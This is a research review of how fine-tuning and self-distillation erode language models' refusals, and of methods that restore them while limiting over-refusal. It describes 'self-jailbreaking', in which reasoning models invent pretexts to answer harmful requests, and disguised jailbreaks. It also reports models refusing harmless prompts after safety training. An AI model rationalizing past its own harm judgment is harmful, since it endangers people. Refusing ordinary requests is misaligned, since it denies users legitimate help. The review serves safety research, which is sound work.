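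If refusals disappear because the training data lacks them, adding a few safety examples should help. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B. The retrained model refused more than 95 percent of requests on two safety benchmarks and kept its scores in mathematics and science.

But missing refusals can't explain recursive self-distillation, in which Qwen3 14B lost refusals it had been practicing.

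### The model still recognizes harm

A refusal takes at least two steps. The model has to recognize that a request is harmful, and that recognition has to affect its answer. Fine-tuning could disrupt the second step without affecting the first. The model would keep its knowledge, including its knowledge of what is harmful, but its answers would depend less on whether a request is harmful.

Cao and colleagues looked for this with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original chat models, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They read the hidden states in two places:

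- At the last token of the request, the model has just processed what the user wants.
- At the last token of the chat template, a set of markers that follows the request, the model is about to produce the first token of its answer.

They tested 138 fine-tuned models. Besides the 105 in the table, these included versions of an eighth chat model and models in which training had changed all the weights. In every model, the probes at the end of the request still scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8 percent of the time. One of these models complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests.

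The probes worked less well just before the answer. Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores. In models whose refusals had weakened, the gap before the answer was typically 38 percent of its original size, compared with 87 percent in the other models. The scores for harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while those for harmless requests had stayed where they were. The gap shrank more in models whose compliance had risen more.

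The requests that a fine-tuned model answered were the ones whose probe scores had moved furthest. A request's original score did little to predict whether the model would answer it, so the answered requests weren't mainly ones that started out borderline. This is some evidence against the idea that the least certain refusals disappear first, although a probe's score is not a refusal probability.

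This account fits well with the one about opening words, because the model computes the start of its answer at the last template token. A change there could replace "I cannot" with something else. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models continue to recognize harm while writing a harmful answer. Signs of this recognition grow stronger as the answer goes on, but they are clear only when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn.

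The evidence has three main weaknesses. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. Pretrained models can also tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the ability to recognize them that survives may not come from safety training. On requests from other sources, the probes did worse even with the original models, and the gap at the end of the request shrank to 84 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusals.

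*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) puts more emphasis on damage to refusal itself. Asif and Amiri identified a small set of directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that are associated with refusing. During fine-tuning, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions also shifted. However, this evidence comes from training on ten harmful examples, which may do a different kind of damage from benign data. The two studies also agree more than they seem to, since both found changes in model activity tied to refusing, and Asif and Amiri's results don't show that the model stopped recognizing harm.

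A direct test would be to restore the original hidden state just before the answer. If the fine-tuned model still complied, the lost link would not explain its weakened refusals.

### The model reasons its way past a refusal

Models that reason before answering can lose refusals in another way. Yong and Bach found that after training on mathematics or code, such models often identified a request as harmful, then made up a reason to help, which they call self-jailbreaking. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, though nothing in the prompt suggested this.

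Nine reasoning models gave harmful answers to StrongREJECT's harmful requests 60 to 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the models they were trained from. These rates are high partly because the judge counted any answer with at least one useful detail as harmful. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers, so it can't account for all of them.

Most of these models learned at least partly from text they hadn't written:

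| Models | Training text |
|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Fixed worked solutions, through SFT |
| Distilled versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | Answers from DeepSeek R1, through SFT |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT, then its own samples in reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Microsoft's code data; method not documented |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | Its own samples in reinforcement learning, after SFT on answers from DeepSeek R1 |
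| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Its own samples in reinforcement learning |

UniReason is therefore the only clear case of self-jailbreaking after training on the model's own samples alone. Yong and Bach list its starting model only as Qwen3 14B, so it's unclear whether that model had been safety trained. If it hadn't, it would have refused less often even before the training on its own samples.

The experiments on cause are stronger than those on origin. Whenever s1.1-7B produced a self-jailbreaking sentence, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer rationalized the request. They then compared the model's hidden states after each version. The original sentences moved the model toward compliance and weakened its internal signal that the request was harmful, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. When they strengthened that signal after a self-jailbreaking sentence,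 the model refused more often.

Rationalizing doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, though. In the version of s1.1-7B with added safety examples, about 37 percent of the safe responses still contained some self-jailbreaking. Models can also lose refusals without reasoning. The models in Cao and colleagues' main experiments answered without reasoning first, and many still became compliant.

This explanation predicts that a reasoning model should refuse more often when it can't reason before answering. Yong and Bach cite earlier work that found this. If a model stayed just as compliant with its reasoning switched off, its compliance would need another explanation.

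### Other habits that disappear

If refusals are vulnerable because training doesn't support them, other habits it doesn't support should disappear too. Self-correction in reasoning models, where a model writes "wait" and checks a step for mistakes, is a useful comparison because it has nothing to do with safety.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* found that this habit weakened when the teacher was given a worked solution. Across five models, checking words such as "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. Words expressing backtracking and doubt fell less, by 2 to 4 percent. The teacher already had the answer, so it had little need to reconsider. It often gave words like "but" and "maybe" a much lower probability than the student did, even in solutions that reached the correct answer.

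A control experiment separated the effect of the solution from that of the student's own text. Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger teacher, always on text that the student had written. The figures in the last two columns are percentages, and the accuracy is an average over three mathematics competitions:

| Training | Words of doubt and checking, share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 37.2 |
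| Teacher without the solution | 1.07 | 39.2 |
| Teacher with the solution | 0.85 | 35.0 |

Training on the student's own text left its habit of reconsidering intact when the teacher had no extra information. The habit weakened only when the training signal discouraged it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report further evidence in *Steering the Teacher*. When they changed the teacher's hidden states to encourage reconsideration, the student went back to reconsidering as often as it originally had, and it was more accurate than with ordinary self-distillation.

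Habits can also fade under SFT when the training answers don't include them. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-8B that normally reasons before it answers. After training on general or coding instructions paired with direct answers, it almost completely stopped reasoning.

So training probably puts more than safety behavior at risk, but not everything it fails to reward. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, models learned chemistry without losing general knowledge or common sense, although the chemistry data rewarded neither. Their refusals and their ability to follow instructions both weakened. Refusing, self-correcting and following instructions all concern how a model responds rather than what it knows. A few tokens, such as "I cannot" or "wait", can determine whether the model does them at all.

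This division isn't exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals without getting worse at following instructions, so training can also affect one habit and spare another. Their training requests were harmful, which may have concentrated the changes on refusals. Researchers could test whether safety is especially vulnerable by using the same recursive method on prompts that call for a harmless habit, such as asking for clarification when a request is unclear. If that habit survived as well as mathematical skill does, the problem would look specific to safety.

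### How much of the contrast comes from measurement?

Refusals may also seem more fragile than skills because of how researchers measure them. A refusal test usually scores each answer as a yes or a no, so a gradual shift in the model's probabilities can look like a sudden loss. Suppose a model always picks the most likely token, and its most likely first token is "I", with probability 0.6. If training lowers that to 0.55, the model gives the same answer. If the probability falls far enough that another token becomes more likely, the whole answer may change.

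Cao and colleagues saw signs of such a delay. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the gap before the answer had typically shrunk to half its original size, close to its final value, after 25 of the 200 updates. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Chance also affected whether a run ended with weakened refusals. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and data set, some of the three runs counted as weakened and others didn't.

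But a threshold doesn't always make refusals look more fragile. In the logistic example, lowering θ by 1 reduces a refusal rate of 99 percent to 97, but a skill score of 70 percent to 46. A refusal rate of 20 percent would fall to 8. Thresholds may therefore help explain why a model stops refusing disguised requests, but they make the loss of direct refusals harder to explain.

The choice of skill tests is a more serious problem. The models in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* did as well as the original models, or better, when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem. They fell behind when allowed more than 32,000 tokens and the originals made use of the extra length. A developer who tested only short solutions would have missed this loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' two skill tests, grade-school mathematics and simple instructions, could miss similar losses.

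The way refusals and skills are measured probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. In some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models, compliance rose by more than 60 points with no drop on either skill test. Cao and colleagues' probes also give a continuous measure, which shows a real change just before the answer and almost none at the end of the request. Harder skill tests, scored by degree instead of as right or wrong, could still narrow the gap. If a model that lost its refusals had lost as much skill on those tests, refusals would not be especially fragile.

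### What is specific to a model's own samples?

Shallow safety training, missing refusals and a weakened link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it could affect a model under any kind of fine-tuning, though most of the evidence for these explanations comes from SFT on answers written by people or other models. Self-jailbreaking depends on the model reasoning before it answers, which both SFT and reinforcement learning can train it to do. The measurement problems apply to every method.

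Training a model on its own text avoids a mismatch between how the model usually begins its answers and how the answers in the data begin, which should make the early updates smaller. But a set of mathematics problems still contains no refusals, and a change in shared weights can still affect how the model answers harmful requests.

Self-distillation adds a cause that ordinary SFT lacks, because the teacher sees extra context that determines which of the student's habits the training reinforces. A teacher that sees a worked solution doesn't need to check its work, and one that sees a remark such as "Excellent" might be slightly less likely to open with a refusal. The effect can build up when the student repeatedly becomes the new teacher.

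The token-by-token comparison from the self-correction study would test this more directly than compliance rates do. If the remark consistently made refusal openings more likely while compliance rose, the teacher's signal could not have removed them.

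## Can a model's own samples preserve or restore its refusals?

A model's own samples can restore refusals if the training data include harmful requests and something leads the model to refuse them. Adding one sentence to the prompt is often enough to make a model refuse when it would otherwise comply. Training the model on those refusals, with the added sentence removed from the prompts, greatly reduces harmful answers, often with little loss of reasoning ability. The main risk is that the model starts refusing harmless requests too.

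### Asking the model to refuse

Safety training often makes reasoning models worse at reasoning, a cost that researchers call the safety tax. One suspected cause is that the model learns from refusals written by another model and picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning. *ThinkSafe* avoids this by having the model write its own refusals:

1. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful prompt after an instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It writes out its reasoning and an answer. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction.
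2. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards any unsafe answers.
3. The model trains on the remaining answers with SFT. The instruction is gone from the prompts, so the model learns to refuse without it.

The data are therefore stale, and the answers to harmful prompts are also off-policy.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3 models and on smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1. The table shows percentage scores before and after training. The rate of harmful replies is averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, including disguised ones. The harmless prompts are 250 prompts from XSTest that look harmful. The reasoning score is the average of four math and science tests.

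| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.6 → 37.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.6 → 22.5 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.8 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.0 → 5.6 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.0 → 55.9 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 57.9 → 39.2 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
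| R1-Distill 8B | 52.0 → 24.9 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |

The rate of harmful replies fell by 11 to 27 points, and no model's reasoning score dropped by more than a point. The gains in reasoning may have little to do with the method, because Qwen3 8B improved mainly on one science test, GPQA, and five other safety methods raised its score there by similar amounts. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and graded the replies for harm, so the grades could favor the method, but the results were similar when WildGuard did the filtering.

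The refusals need to include the model's reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3 4B's reasoning score after training was 57.8 instead of 77.2. They suspect that learning to reason for some prompts and not for others disrupts the model's habit of reasoning.

### Are ordinary refusals too scarce?

A simpler method would be to sample answers without the instruction and keep the safe ones. The researchers tried a strict version on Qwen3 8B, sampling five answers to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. Their combined safety score is the average of the three harmful-reply rates and the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better. The score was 19.6 before training, 21.3 after training on the filtered answers, and 4.5 after ThinkSafe.

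The strict filter removes the prompts that the model most needs training on. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability a, the filter keeps that prompt with probability a⁵, which is 77 percent when a is 0.95 but only 3 percent when a is 0.5. Under the f − p rule, training on the remaining prompts has little effect because f and p are both close to 1. Nearly all the answers in the filtered data are safe, and p was already high on those prompts.

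The filter causes part of the scarcity. The researchers didn't test a looser rule that keeps any prompt with at least one safe answer. Such a rule would keep 97 percent of the prompts where a is 0.5, but only about 5 percent where a is 0.01. The instruction is most useful for prompts where a is this low.

With the instruction, Llama-Guard-3 classified 95.2 percent of Qwen3 0.6B's answers to harmful prompts as safe, and 99.8 percent of Qwen3 8B's. The instruction did not change the weights, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse. Adding that one sentence made refusals probable after some requests where they had been improbable. The low-probability hypothesis therefore describes these models fairly well on many harmful prompts, but improbable refusals can still be recovered. This may not hold for a model that has had no safety training.

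A safe answer isn't always a refusal, and some requests are harder to get a model to refuse than these figures suggest. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues used a similar method to teach Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, which it originally refused only 9 percent of the time. They required WildGuard to confirm each refusal. One attempt with the instruction failed on 20 percent of about 40,000 prompts, and retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2 percent. Without the retries, the data would have lacked the prompts the model was least likely to refuse.

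### Are fresh samples better?

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces ThinkSafe's saved answers with fresh ones. Its method, OPSA, is on-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher. The teacher is given an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and an instruction to be helpful if it is harmless.

The teacher has to be safer than the student for this to work. To choose the instruction, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. If the model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the instruction's "teacher flip rate" is 45 percent. In each of three models, training with an instruction that had a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful replies, although they compared only three instructions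 per model.

The next table compares OPSA with the OPSA paper's own reproduction of ThinkSafe. Each cell gives the original model's score, then the scores after ThinkSafe and OPSA, in percent. The column for refusals of harmless prompts omits the original score, which was below 2 percent for all five models. The reasoning scores include coding.

| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning |
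|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

All five models kept more reasoning ability after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, by 3 points on average. More than half of that advantage came from one coding test, HumanEval. Four of the five models also gave fewer harmful replies after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, but OPSA made Qwen3 1.7B refuse harmless prompts more than twice as often as ThinkSafe did.

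Fu and colleagues attribute these gains to training on the student's own fresh text. But the two methods also differ in the instruction, the loss and the treatment of harmless prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate freshness. The ThinkSafe researchers ran a closer comparison on Qwen3 0.6B, in which on-policy self-distillation used ThinkSafe's own instruction:

| Training | Combined safety score (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
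|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

The version with the penalty trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on saved answers to harmless prompts. It used no fresh samples, yet it closed nearly all of the reasoning gap and had the best safety score. The instruction and the constraint on harmless prompts therefore seem to matter at least as much as fresh samples for restoring refusals.

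The strength of training also matters. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3 0.6B's reasoning score by one point in the original work, which used LoRA, and by seven points in Fu and colleagues' reproduction, which updated all the weights. The reproduction also removed more of the harmful replies. The two sets of tests differ, but the results suggest a trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving reasoning, similar to the one between learning a new skill and retaining old ones.

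Using 500 harmful examples, Fu and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement between the teacher and the original model was in the first ten tokens, on words such as "Sure" and "Here". *EOPSA* (2026) similarly reports that about 80 percent of the loss falls on about 8 percent of tokens. Many of the other differences concern style, and training on them can damage general abilities, so EOPSA trains only on the tokens that affect safety. These findings fit the theory that a few opening words determine whether a model refuses. They also explain how a method can change refusals greatly while leaving most of an answer unchanged.

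### Answering a disguised request like a plain one

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* uses a model's refusal of a plain request to teach it to refuse a disguised version:

1. The student receives the disguised request and writes an answer.
2. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the student learns from a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that sees the plain request.
3. On ordinary prompts, the teacher and student see the same text, and training keeps the student close to the teacher. The researchers call this the benign anchor.
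4. After each round, the updated student becomes the next teacher, and the researchers collect new disguised requests that still work.

The Llama teacher also received an instruction to refuse. The researchers compared the method with DAT, an earlier defense that uses SFT on a prescribed refusal. They tested 100 harmful requests, each with several kinds of disguise, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. All figures are percentages:

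| Model | Requests broken | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, self-distillation | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

Self-distillation also taught Qwen to refuse in general, while DAT mostly taught it one refusal phrase. After DAT, the log-probability of the model's own stock refusal rose by 4.0 per token, but that of refusals in other wordings fell by 33 to 46. After self-distillation, the log-probability of every tested group of refusals rose by 0.8 to 1.6 per token, and harmful answers became less likely.

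Because the student writes the text, it gets feedback even after it has begun to comply. This should help it recover from a bad opening. The paper proves a limit for any point in an answer:

|student's chance of refusing − teacher's chance of refusing| ≤ √(K / 2)

K is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's over the rest of the answer. If the teacher would still refuse 95 percent of the time and K is 0.02, the student must refuse at least 85 percent of the time. The training loss only approximates K, so a low loss doesn't guarantee this. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, Qwen sometimes still refused directly after self-distillation, but never after DAT.

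Each round starts with a new teacher, so this is a slow form of the recursion that removed refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. Here it strengthened refusals, because the teacher was given the plain request and was more likely to refuse than the student, which was given a disguised version.

### Refusals written by another model

Refusals from a safer model don't necessarily make a student safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned three chat models on answers by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. They repeated the training with only o1-mini's simple refusals. The table gives percentages before training, after training on all the answers, and after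 training on the simple refusals:

| Student | Successful jailbreaks | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 / 13.9 / 5.9 | 70.4 / 62.6 / 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 / 21.6 / 12.0 | 60.6 / 53.0 / 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 / 8.3 / 4.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 / 87.7 |

Training on all the answers raised the success rate of jailbreaks by as much as 16.6 points, for Gemma, though the small rise for Llama was not statistically significant. About a third of o1-mini's answers were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary responses, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. Training without these responses made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, but not Gemma. The content of the answers therefore explains much of the harm to safety, but not the loss in mathematics, which remained when the boundary responses were left out.

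Zhang and colleagues didn't try refusals written by the students themselves, so this experiment can't show whether those would have worked better. They also used o1-mini's answers without checking each one for safety.

ThinkSafe tested more directly whether it matters which model writes the refusals. Qwen3 1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B wrote refusals using the same instruction, and each model was then trained on the other's data. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own refusals. But R1-Distill's combined safety score improved more with Qwen's refusals (14.3 points) than with its own (8.0). Another model's refusals can therefore teach safety well, and the clearer advantage of a model's own refusals is that they damage its reasoning less.

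### Replaying old behavior

The methods described so far restore refusals that a model has lost or add ones it never had. A developer teaching a model a new skill would rather the model keep the refusals it already has. The usual way to do this is replay, which mixes examples of old behavior into the new training.

Marek and colleagues tried self-generated replay on a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while training it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To generate the replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. It produced what looked like pretraining data, including the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

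The penalty preserved old abilities by holding the model to its own earlier predictions, and it worked equally well on text from another source. Ordinary SFT on that outside text caused more forgetting than no replay at all.

Marek and colleagues didn't measure safety. Their results give little reason to expect this kind of replay to protect refusals, because text resembling articles and code rarely contains a user asking for something harmful. A natural extension would be to save the original model's answers to harmful prompts and apply the penalty to those too.

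Other work suggests that small amounts of replay could be enough. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), including two replayed examples in each batch of 32 prevented a later loss of reasoning under gentle training and reduced the loss under harsher training. This worked whether the model itself or another model had written the replayed solutions. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports a similar result for safety. After a model had learned a safety task and then another skill, retraining it on 5 percent of the safety data nearly restored its original safety score, with a small loss on the new skill. Because the retraining came after the model had lost safety, the result doesn't show that mixing in 5 percent from the start would have prevented the loss.

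### Refusing too much

Each method that strengthens refusals can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

After adversarial self-distillation, Qwen2.5 14B answered only 31 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, though its MMLU score barely changed. It often reacted to single words. Its refusal rate rose from 8 to 68 percent for prompts that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, and from 4 to 64 percent for figures of speech. When asked how to end a Python process, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

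When the researchers trained Llama for one round without the benign anchor, the model answered none of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 76 percent with the anchor. But the anchor ties each round's student to the latest teacher rather than the original model, so small increases in refusals could build up over several rounds. The researchers didn't test an anchor tied to the original model.

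López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on its own refusals of political manipulation, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 2 to 74 percent. The apparent improvement in general safety was partly a tendency to refuse anything that looked sensitive.

Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal, especially when the model wrote the answers itself. In one comparison, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2 percent with another model's answers to the harmless examples and 5.2 percent with the model's own, though using its own also led to slightly more unsafe answers. López-Ávila and colleagues also added harmless political requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. On new pairs of such requests, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, while refusals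 of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 percent.

Self-distillation can also target over-refusal. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sensitive prompts to bring out a legitimate need, then use the new prompts to write more helpful answers. They kept the answers that a judge found more helpful than the original answers and trained each model to give them in response to the original prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent after training on answers from a much larger model. Two Mistral models did not improve.

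Manoranjan and colleagues found little sign that filtering for helpfulness also selected against proper refusals, though it easily could. Llama-Guard-3 rated 91.5 to 100 percent of the new answers safe, depending on the model and data. On prompts that deserve a refusal, the models mostly still refused, and the few answers they gave instead were safe.

### Checks for anyone training on a model's own samples

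Developers who choose training settings partly by how well a model retains its abilities need to include harmful requests in their retention tests. Some of these requests should be disguised, because refusals of disguised requests often weaken more than refusals of plain ones. The tests should also include requests close to the new skill, such as requests for malicious code when a model is learning to program, and harmless prompts that look harmful.

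Evaluations should report safety separately from skill, and should count harmful prompts answered and harmless prompts refused as separate errors. Fu and colleagues' combined score for Qwen3 1.7B was 3 points better with OPSA than with ThinkSafe, even though the model refused more than twice as many harmless prompts with OPSA.

The tests also need enough prompts. Suppose two models both refuse 90 percent of harmful requests. If each is tested independently on 50 requests, chance alone will often make their measured rates differ by several points, and the difference will exceed 12 points about one time in twenty. With 440 requests each, the 12-point margin shrinks to about 4 points.

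When training has several rounds, the developer should test the model after each one and compare it with the original model as well as the previous version. A loss of 3 points per round could be mistaken for noise each time but would add up to 15 points after five rounds. A developer who tests only at the end can also miss a better stopping point. In some of López-Ávila and colleagues' runs, further training reduced over-refusal but made harmful answers more common.

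For self-distillation, a second run with a frozen teacher shows whether updating the teacher contributes to the loss of refusals. If refusals hold with the frozen teacher but weaken with the updated one, the developer can update the teacher less often or keep it frozen. During training, the developer can also compare the frozen model's probabilities for the first few tokens of answers to harmful requests with those of the model being trained. This could reveal a shift toward compliance before the refusal rate falls.
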